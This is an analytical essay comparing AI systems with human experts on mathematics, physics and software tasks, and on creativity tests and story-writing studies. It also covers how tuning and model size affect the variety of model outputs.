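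To avoid relying on a few spectacular cases, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months by AI systems and by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so at this rate the field is solving its best-known problems 16 times faster than in its best earlier year. AI systems and the people using them have thus surpassed the entire profession as it worked before these models existed.

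Models do more than test examples until one works. djbinder found no sign that they mostly find counterexamples, which suit trying many candidates and checking each one. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October collection, the share was 21%. Selection may still matter a lot, since models can search for proofs as well.

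### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison with specialists on more ordinary research. It collects 50 unpublished problems from physicists, of the sort a supervisor might give a new doctoral student. In one, the solver has to find a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Other experts would have needed several days, and few would have known both the physics and the numerical methods.

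GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both solved 46, which suggests that the models have memorised large parts of the literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. The one problem that no model solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

No panel of physicists sat the same test, so we can't compare the 98% with a human score. But the problems cover 11 areas, from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The best models have therefore surpassed every individual in breadth. The best evidence about performance within a specialism comes from the marking. Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong, but in each case the contributing expert had made a subtle error,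 and the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. On those problems Astra was more accurate than a specialist working in their own area, although the expert may have checked an unimportant calculation less carefully than one meant for publication.

Chandra and colleagues chose problems that need known techniques and little originality. As of October, they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and they propose new problems that focus on details physicists find dull. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions.

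### METR's comparisons with professionals

METR compares models with people who attempted the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve to find a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They started each task with little background on it, as a new employee or freelancer would.

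*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that took successful people 27 hours, which does not by itself make it superhuman. Direct comparison with people is stronger evidence, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the professionals who tried them.

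People still did better than models at judging quality. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An employee who knows a project well is harder for a model to outperform than a freelancer new to it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation, but METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Models have overtaken skilled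 freelancers on well-specified programming tasks, but this is much weaker evidence that they have overtaken experienced staff on their own projects.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. METR measures a task's length by the average time of the people who succeeded at it. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then look harder for people. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

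### Forecasts and later explanations

No scaling law appears to have forecast any of these results. The nearest attempt was Branwen's 2020 extrapolation, which gave dates for when models would match people at predicting text but did not cover theorems. The forecasts that people recorded were based on trends over time or on judgement.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours suggests the original forecast was fairly accurate,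 although that figure comes from a different set of tasks.

The forecast in the forum post *METR Time Horizons* has been less accurate so far. The post put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November, METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. Extending such trends is risky because equal multiples of human time are not equally difficult steps for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

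Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems said that AI systems would probably soon solve math problems that no human had solved. The prediction was correct, but it gave no date and named no problem, and AI systems had already solved a few Erdős problems. It would have been equally correct if they had produced a dozen minor results in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis had remained unsolved.

Most of what people now say about these successes is explanation after the fact. Epoch AI's point that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers fits the weak results on designing tests and choosing research problems, and the best-of-n calculation shows why a good judge should matter so much. But knowing that answers can be checked would have been of limited use for forecasting, because it may indicate which fields models will do well in first but not which problems they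 will solve or when. All 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried have proofs or disproofs that a program could check in principle, if they can be settled at all, yet the model made little or no progress on about nine in ten of them.

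## Creative work compared with people's

Short stories have no equivalent of a proof checker, so people have to judge them, and readers with different training often disagree. Anyone who calls a model superhuman at creative work therefore has to name the judges, as well as the task and the people the model is being compared with.

### Two tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists often test divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as holding down papers with a brick. Raters usually score the answers for originality, which is slow and depends on their taste.

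The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. People name ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program then compares the words using embeddings, lists of numbers that place words close together if they appear in similar contexts. The score is

score = 100 × (1 − s)

where s is the average similarity between pairs of words, with 1 for identical words and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten kinds of kitchen equipment would score badly. A typical person's list has an s of about 0.2, which gives a score of 80.

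Chatbots did well on these tests from the start. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the association task. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, gave GPT-4 and 151 people both tests, plus a third about the consequences of unlikely events, and GPT-4 did better on all three. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, and the people in these studies were not creative professionals.

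How people compare with chatbots on the Alternative Uses Task depends on whether researchers use average or best answers. Koivisto and Grassini compared 256 people with three chatbots in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023). The chatbots' answers were better on average, partly because people also gave poor ones, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded theirs. In a replication, *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, the chatbots also had better top answers under the original conditions, but that lead disappeared when people had better instructions and more time. The top answers are the more useful comparison because someone who needs one good idea can ignore the bad ones. In another early experiment with this task, Haase and Hanel (2023) found that only 9.4% of people were more creative than the best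 chatbot, according to *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025).

### The most creative people

Two much larger studies used the association task. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the more creative half of participants.

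If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so a model could outscore three quarters of all people and still fall short of it. At a high temperature, GPT-4 outscored 72% of the people tested. Chen and Ding's figure for the same model was 96%, so the percentile depends heavily on the settings and the human sample. The comparison favors the people because the researchers picked the top half using the same scores that they compared with the models'. Some of those people were lucky with one list and would probably do worse on a second try, whereas each model's score was an average over 500 lists.

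In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and others compared answers from 9,198 people with 215,542 answers from models. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), both groups averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85. The top people consistently outscored even the most advanced models in the study, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek. *揭示人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的本质差异与协作潜力* (2025), a summary by the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, adds that telling a model to act like a genius did not reliably help and that raising the temperature eventually produced nonsense.

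Some models therefore outperform typical adults on this task, but these studies provide no evidence that any outperforms the most creative adults. It is also unclear whether the task measures creativity in models at all.

### Random words beat every model

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew random nouns from a large lexical database and scored them as if they were answers to the association task. The random lists scored higher than every family of models at every temperature. Most families also scored higher when the researchers told them to maximise the test score. Anyone with the scoring program could search for the ten words with the highest possible score and beat every person who has taken the test, without any creativity.

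The test can still be useful for people, because they don't normally answer with random words and their scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests. A model's score may not give the same information. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models score higher when asked for different words than when asked for any ten words. This shows that the models follow the instructions, but a random word generator would pass the same check.

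Nakajima and colleagues therefore required the ten words to relate to a given cue while still being as different from each other as possible. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "harmony", "fragmentation" and "coalition". A model qualifies if its words are clearly closer to the cue, on average, than random words are, so random nouns fail. Its score is then the average difference between its words, as in the original test.

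Every model qualified. The smaller, faster models generally scored highest, while the larger, more advanced ones kept closer to the cue and gave less varied words. In a small comparison with 99 human answers, many of the advanced models also kept closer to the cue than people did. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that scale and later training make models more conservative, but they did not vary the two separately to test this.

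The result is weaker evidence against scale than it seems. To qualify, a model's answers only have to be more relevant to the cue than random words are, and any further relevance doesn't improve its ranking. The ranking therefore favours models whose answers stray as far from the cue as the rule allows, and a stricter rule could reverse it. When Nakajima and colleagues plotted variety against relevance, both small and advanced models were among those that no other model beat on both measures.

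### Short stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that people had posted on an online writing forum with 100 written by five models. Readers rated each story on 11 qualities, using a five-point scale, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

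The models scored higher than people, by a statistically significant margin, on authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration (3.54 against 3.17). Differences on the other nine qualities weren't significant. The difference in authenticity could easily be luck. If the 11 qualities were independent and there were no real differences, there would still be a 24% chance of at least one result that strong. The study supports the claim that models write as well as people who post stories online, who are mostly amateurs, but it doesn't show that models write better.

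Automatic measures can give the opposite result. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that human haiku and film synopses ranged more widely in meaning than GPT-4's. Their measure was much like the association score, but applied to the words of a whole text. Earlier research had found that this measure correlates with readers' ratings of short narratives. But in Tutone and colleagues' data, stories whose sentences differed more in meaning tended to get slightly lower creativity ratings. The wider range of meaning in people's writing may therefore not earn it higher ratings from readers.

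### Imitating famous authors

Trained writers are harder to beat. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited writers from top US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

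Readers then saw a human passage and a model's passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, the odds for the model are p/(1 − p) and the odds for the human are (1 − p)/p. The ratio of the two is

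OR = (p / (1 − p))²

When judging quality, trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's writing 58% of the time (an odds ratio of 1.87). The table shows all the odds ratios converted to percentages.

| Readers and question | Chose the prompted models | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
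| General readers, match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Whether the prompted models were superhuman depends on who judges them. General readers slightly preferred the models' prose to trained writers' prose, while other trained writers clearly preferred the human prose. The general readers also hardly agreed with each other about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers.

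After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's writing. The trained writers preferred it on quality by a small margin (95% confidence interval 52% to 63%), but they were the most demanding judges in the experiment.

Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81 per author. Fine-tuning also removed many of the usual signs of machine writing, such as clichés. A detection program flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on a few books did not make the model larger, so its poor results with trained writers were probably due in large part to its default style, and it could write better than it did with a simple prompt. The amount of text by each author made almost no difference.

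This is good evidence of superhuman performance relative to trained writers, but on a narrow task. The writers were imitating someone else's style, and the famous authors themselves did not take part. The instructions specified the content in detail, so the task did not require inventing a story worth telling. A 450-word passage is only about a page long, and Chakrabarty and colleagues considered the models of the time unable to keep a long narrative coherent on their own. We can infer little from the experiment about how well a 2026 model would do with only a prompt, or whether it could write a good novel.

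### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Research ideas can be tested more rigorously than stories because people can carry them out. In an earlier experiment by Si and others, experts rated a model's research proposals as more novel than other experts' proposals. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from the model, and reviewers scored the finished projects.

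The table shows how the average scores changed between proposal and finished project, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Score | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's proposals scored higher than the experts' on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Once the projects were finished, the model's ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. The model had lost its lead, but the second gap was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether the experts' ideas were better. The evidence here supports "superhuman" only for how novel a proposal looks to experts.

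Selection probably explains part of the drop. The system used a model to generate 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament with a model as judge. The winners probably owed some of their high scores to the judge's mistakes. If human reviewers prefer the same things in a written idea, they will make the same mistakes, and only running the experiment will reveal them. Nobody had picked the experts' ideas from a pool of thousands, so their scores would have dropped less for this reason.

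Both experiments predate the 2026 models. Those models may have better ideas, though METR's poor results with test designs are a reason for doubt.

### Models as judges of creativity

Researchers often have a model judge the work because people take a long time to read stories and carry out research ideas. Tutone and colleagues also had a model judge their 200 stories. It gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, and the human stories an average of 4.90. It preferred the models' stories on all 11 qualities, although human readers had found little difference.

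The judge was not much better at comparing human stories with each other. Its rankings had a correlation with readers' rankings of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which has a lot to do with length and detail. The judge's creativity scores were also most closely tied to elaboration, whereas readers' creativity scores were more closely tied to novelty, surprise and value. A writer could therefore probably get higher scores from this judge by adding description. The judge would probably give 100 model-written stories a 5 each, so a developer couldn't use its scores to pick the most creative one.

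Short practical ideas are easier to judge. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models and three trained people rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average rating had a correlation of 0.50 with the people's, and individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. By the earlier calculation for picking the best draft, a judge with a correlation of 0.50 gets half the gain of a perfect one. The people's ratings also contain errors, so the models may be somewhat better judges than this suggests. Several of the six models were also small and cheap.

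Lyu and colleagues then tested how much context affects creativity ratings. They showed 1,195 people descriptions of crowdfunded products, some with an extra sentence about, for example, the brand or how fashionable the product was. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points, but the models' ratings by only 0.01. A model that ignores such information will be worse at predicting what people will call creative, though ignoring it isn't obviously a fault, because a famous brand doesn't make an invention more original.

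Model judges also don't share one consistent bias. The six models in this study treated novelty as the most important standard. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that models reviewing scientific papers pay less attention to novelty and more to technical validity than expert reviewers do.

### Does creative quality grow with scale?

To find a scaling law for creative quality, researchers would have to train models of different sizes in the same way and have people judge their work. None of these studies did that. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 existing models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the association task, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 1.5 points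 higher on average, a small gain compared with the standard deviation of 6.6 points among people. A curve with shrinking gains fitted the scores better than a straight line, and the same was true of film synopses scored by their range of meaning.

The gains may shrink because ten English words can only be so unrelated, which limits the score any model can reach on the test. The sizes of the closed models are also estimates, and the models differ in much more than size. The study gives little reason to expect readers to see the same slowdown in the quality of stories.

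Readers' votes come closer to measuring creative quality. On LM Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, with a separate ranking for creative writing. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 18 open models. The creative writing ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall ranking, 0.89 with the instruction-following ranking, 0.67 with mathematics and 0.63 with coding.

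That 0.94 is high partly because the creative writing votes are a subset of all the votes, and the same kind of user casts them. But Wang and colleagues argue that creative work has to be good as well as new, and that quality depends partly on general ability. Another of their results fits this. They divided the questions in a graduate-level science test into fifths by how unusual the wording was, then ranked the models by their scores on each fifth. The ranking from the fifth with the most ordinary wording had a correlation of 0.10 with the creative writing ranking. For the two fifths with the most unusual wording, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.22. Even a science test seems to contain some information about creative writing, mainly in its unusually worded questions.

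The ratings also show a modest effect of size within one family. Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters have creative writing ratings of 1277, 1334 and 1349. A model with an Elo lead of d points is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, so users would prefer the largest of the three to the smallest about 60% of the time. The difference between the two larger models is within the margin of error. Factors other than size also matter, since the smallest Gemma is well ahead of Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters and a rating of 1212.

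This correlation among released models isn't a scaling law, because it doesn't relate creative quality to loss or to the computing power used in training. It does suggest that models with more general ability will usually write in a way that voters prefer, so forecasts of general ability might help predict which models will write best. We can't use them to predict when a model will surpass professional writers, because the ranking includes no human writers. For that comparison, people would have to submit work under the same conditions.

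Even then, a forecast based on scale could miss large jumps. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on one author's books raised the share of trained writers who preferred its passage from 27% to 58%. That is a gain of about 230 Elo points, compared with a gap of 188 between the best and worst of the 18 open models. The comparison is rough because the readers and tasks were different, but it suggests that such fine-tuning can matter as much as all the differences between Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, and Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026.

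## Novelty and variety as models grow

A model may give nearly the same story to different people, and a reader who sees only one story won't notice this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In three separate answers, a woman named Elara vanished and her side of the bed was cold. Any of the three might do well against a human story, but the second and third add little to the first. A model's stories can therefore become more alike even as each one gets better.

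### How answers become alike

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often people write each thing. Suppose people who need a metaphor for time choose a river 40% of the time, a thief 25%, a weaver 15%, a fire 12% and a glacier 8%. A perfect predictor would produce them at the same rates. Two of its answers would be the same 27% of the time, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

Real base models are somewhat less varied than this. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared text by Olmo 3 7B, an open model, with its training text. The model's continuations were 12% less varied when it sampled each token from its probabilities, and 33% less varied when it always chose the most probable token.

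Two later steps favour the commonest answer even more. One is a low temperature, as in the chess experiment. The other is tuning on human preferences, in which raters compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters like familiar text for its own sake, so the reward for an answer is roughly

reward = quality + α ln p

where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the taste for the familiar. This kind of training usually also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

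p^γ × e^(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels out, and tuning raises their probabilities to the power γ, as a low temperature would.

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, which gave an α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Some of this preference may be for quality, since clear prose is often more predictable than muddled prose.

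In the table, tuning squares the probabilities of the five metaphors (γ = 2), and a temperature of 0.5 squares them again.

| | Base model | After tuning | After tuning, at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| Thief | 25% | 24% | 13% |
| Weaver | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Fire | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Glacier | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two answers coincide | 27% | 43% | 73% |
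| Different metaphors in ten answers, on average | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

This loss of variety has no benefit if all five metaphors are equally good. If some are bad, the quality factor makes them rarer, so the average answer improves as the range narrows. Original answers are also often less useful. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), ratings of originality and usefulness correlated at −0.49 on the Alternative Uses Task.

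The sharpening can be much stronger than in the table. *SimpleStrat* describes a model that played rock 99 times out of 100 in rock-paper-scissors. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when tuned models chose among options that should have been equally likely, more than 94% of the calls produced the same option.

### Experiments with model size

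Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, tested size on 1,859 programming problems. In 1,308 of them, a model has to combine techniques from different areas of programming. In the other 551, the instructions forbid the usual approaches. The researchers measured novelty as the distance between the model's program u and a reference program v:

N(u, v) = (1 − cosine similarity of their embeddings) + (1 − J)

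J is the share of four-character sequences that the two programs have in common. For the combined problems, the references are the programs each problem came from. For the restricted problems, the reference is a solution written without the restrictions.

Among tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models solved more problems, but the novelty of their solutions fell or levelled off. The overall creativity score, which multiplies correctness by novelty, rose mainly because more of the programs worked. In a separate comparison, turning on a reasoning mode made almost no difference to results on the combined problems but clearly improved them on the restricted ones. Reasoning may let a model discard a forbidden approach and look for another.

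The novelty average includes programs that fail, so a small model can score well with strange code that doesn't work. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the restricted problems, the published averages imply a novelty of about 0.36 for working programs and 0.47 for all programs. On the combined problems, though, its working programs were more novel than average.

In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for molecules with a given property, such as being able to pass from the blood into the brain, and checked the results with software. An output counted as fully creative only if it had the property, was absent from a reference collection of known molecules and did not repeat another output in the batch. The share of such outputs fell from 55.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 20.5% for the 70-billion-parameter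 version. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 39.4% to 12.6%.

The larger models met the requirements more often but repeated themselves much more. The larger model is the better choice for a chemist who needs one molecule with the right property, but the smaller would give about three times as many different candidates per attempt to a chemist who needs variety.

Examples in the prompt had a similar effect on GPT-3.5. When Tao and colleagues showed it ten molecules that act on a particular protein, its success rate rose from 3% to 70%. The share of unique outputs fell from 97% to 41%, so the share of fully creative outputs rose only from 3% to 11%.

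### Size or tuning

All the Qwen models had been tuned, and the Llama models probably had too, so neither experiment separates the effects of tuning from those of size. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, held the size at 7 billion parameters and followed Olmo 3 through several kinds of later training. Two fully tuned versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, while versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% on average.

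The largest single loss of variety, 62%, came when the model learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models. Further training on a broader set of examples restored part of it. On story prompts, 16 answers from the base model had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different stories, compared with 2.6 for the tuned versions. Yet a judge model preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Tuning can therefore raise judged quality and reduce variety without any change in model size.

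West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, varied both model size and tuning. They had Llama 3.1 models play two games against a program that had access to the models' move probabilities and countered the most likely move, so predictable players lost. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
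|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu 3, another tuned version | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The larger base model did better than the smaller one in both games. The larger model did worse than the smaller one with Meta's tuning, but better with Tulu's. At both sizes, the tuned versions did worse than the base model. But when asked to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, the larger models, including the base models, chose numbers less evenly than the smaller ones, and the tuned models strongly favoured 7.

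West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest between 70-billion-parameter models. On all four topics, readers chose a poem by the base model as the most original, but they never chose one as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so tuning a model on such preferences would do little to reward originality.

Tuning is thus the better-supported cause of the loss of variety, and the evidence on size alone is mixed. Nakajima and colleagues got less varied words from advanced models on the conditional association task, but either tuning or size could be the cause. Tuning can also increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the target text, and that fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target whether it started too high or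 too low.

### Similar answers from different models

Falling loss is a reason to expect base models trained on the same text to become more alike, because two models with no reducible loss on that text would assign identical probabilities. Users who ask several models for ideas might then get little more variety than if they asked one model several times. Falling loss is not, however, a reason to expect a base model to become less varied than its training text.

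*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to measure the similarity of 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

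These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how two different ideas on the same topic would score. Unrelated answers to different requests score only about 0.11, but they don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison suggested.

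Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted metaphors for time by content. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 recent models and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models in the original study. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

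In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave two sets of prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared models from different providers that came out at around the same time. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between embeddings (1 minus the similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over this period. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Both downward trends appeared in all 1,000 resamplings of the models.

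The larger drop may exaggerate how much the ideas converged. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, so the drop could partly reflect lists becoming more alike in length or layout. The models also changed in size, training data and tuning over those three years, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of size.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence with a benchmark that compares the content of inventions. In it, 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, invented things by connecting unrelated ones. For example, one model started from a vacuum cleaner that removes dust mites from a mattress and invented a drone that removes barnacles from a blue whale. One in five inventions shared at least two invented properties with another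 model's invention for the same item. Such overlaps were 2.3 times as likely between models from the same provider.

Nearly every model scored higher than the 75 people who did the same tasks. But people's answers covered a different range of meanings than the models' did, so adding people to a group of models might increase variety more than adding another model.

### Remedies for sameness

A higher temperature reverses the sharpening but also makes bad answers more likely. If tuning has raised the probabilities to the power γ, a temperature of γ restores the base model's mix among equally good answers, but it also weakens the quality factor from e^(quality/β) to e^(quality/(βγ)). In the molecule experiment, raising the temperature of the smaller Llama 3 from 0.25 to 1 increased variety without reducing the success rate, but the success rate fell at 1.25 and 1.5.

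In some tuned models, the sharpening is too strong to undo by raising the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found gaps of more than 14 nats between a model's most likely option and the alternatives. Even at a temperature of 2, a 14-nat gap leaves the top option about 1,100 times as likely as the alternative.

Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts a model to give several answers at once, each with a probability. The most likely response to such a prompt is a varied list, so even a model tuned to strongly favor its most likely answers can produce variety. Creative writing produced with this method was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as writing from an ordinary prompt. On poems, a tuned model with 70 billion parameters kept 67% of its base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with an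 ordinary prompt. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, so size may even help variety when models are prompted this way.

Much of the gain may come simply from asking for several answers. People rated how different pairs of jokes were, on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes from ordinary prompts scored 1.83, those from a request for a list of five scored 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling had a larger advantage over a plain list for poems and stories. On simple questions with many right answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for all the answers, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities.

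Variety also affects how useful a model's output is for training. Zhang and colleagues had models write sets of 1,000 mathematics questions, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned smaller models on the questions and solutions. The smaller models' average test accuracy was 32.8% before this training, 30.6% after training on questions from an ordinary prompt, and 36.1% after training on questions from verbalized sampling.

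Rewording the prompt increases the variety of ideas less than embedding measures indicate. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings. The one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one embedding measure of variety from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the researchers could classify did fall, from 48% to about 35%.

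Other methods change more than the wording. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models reasoned in languages other than English, which raised their scores for distinct answers by 5.3 to 7.7 points on average. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples across them, and covered up to five times as many valid answers.

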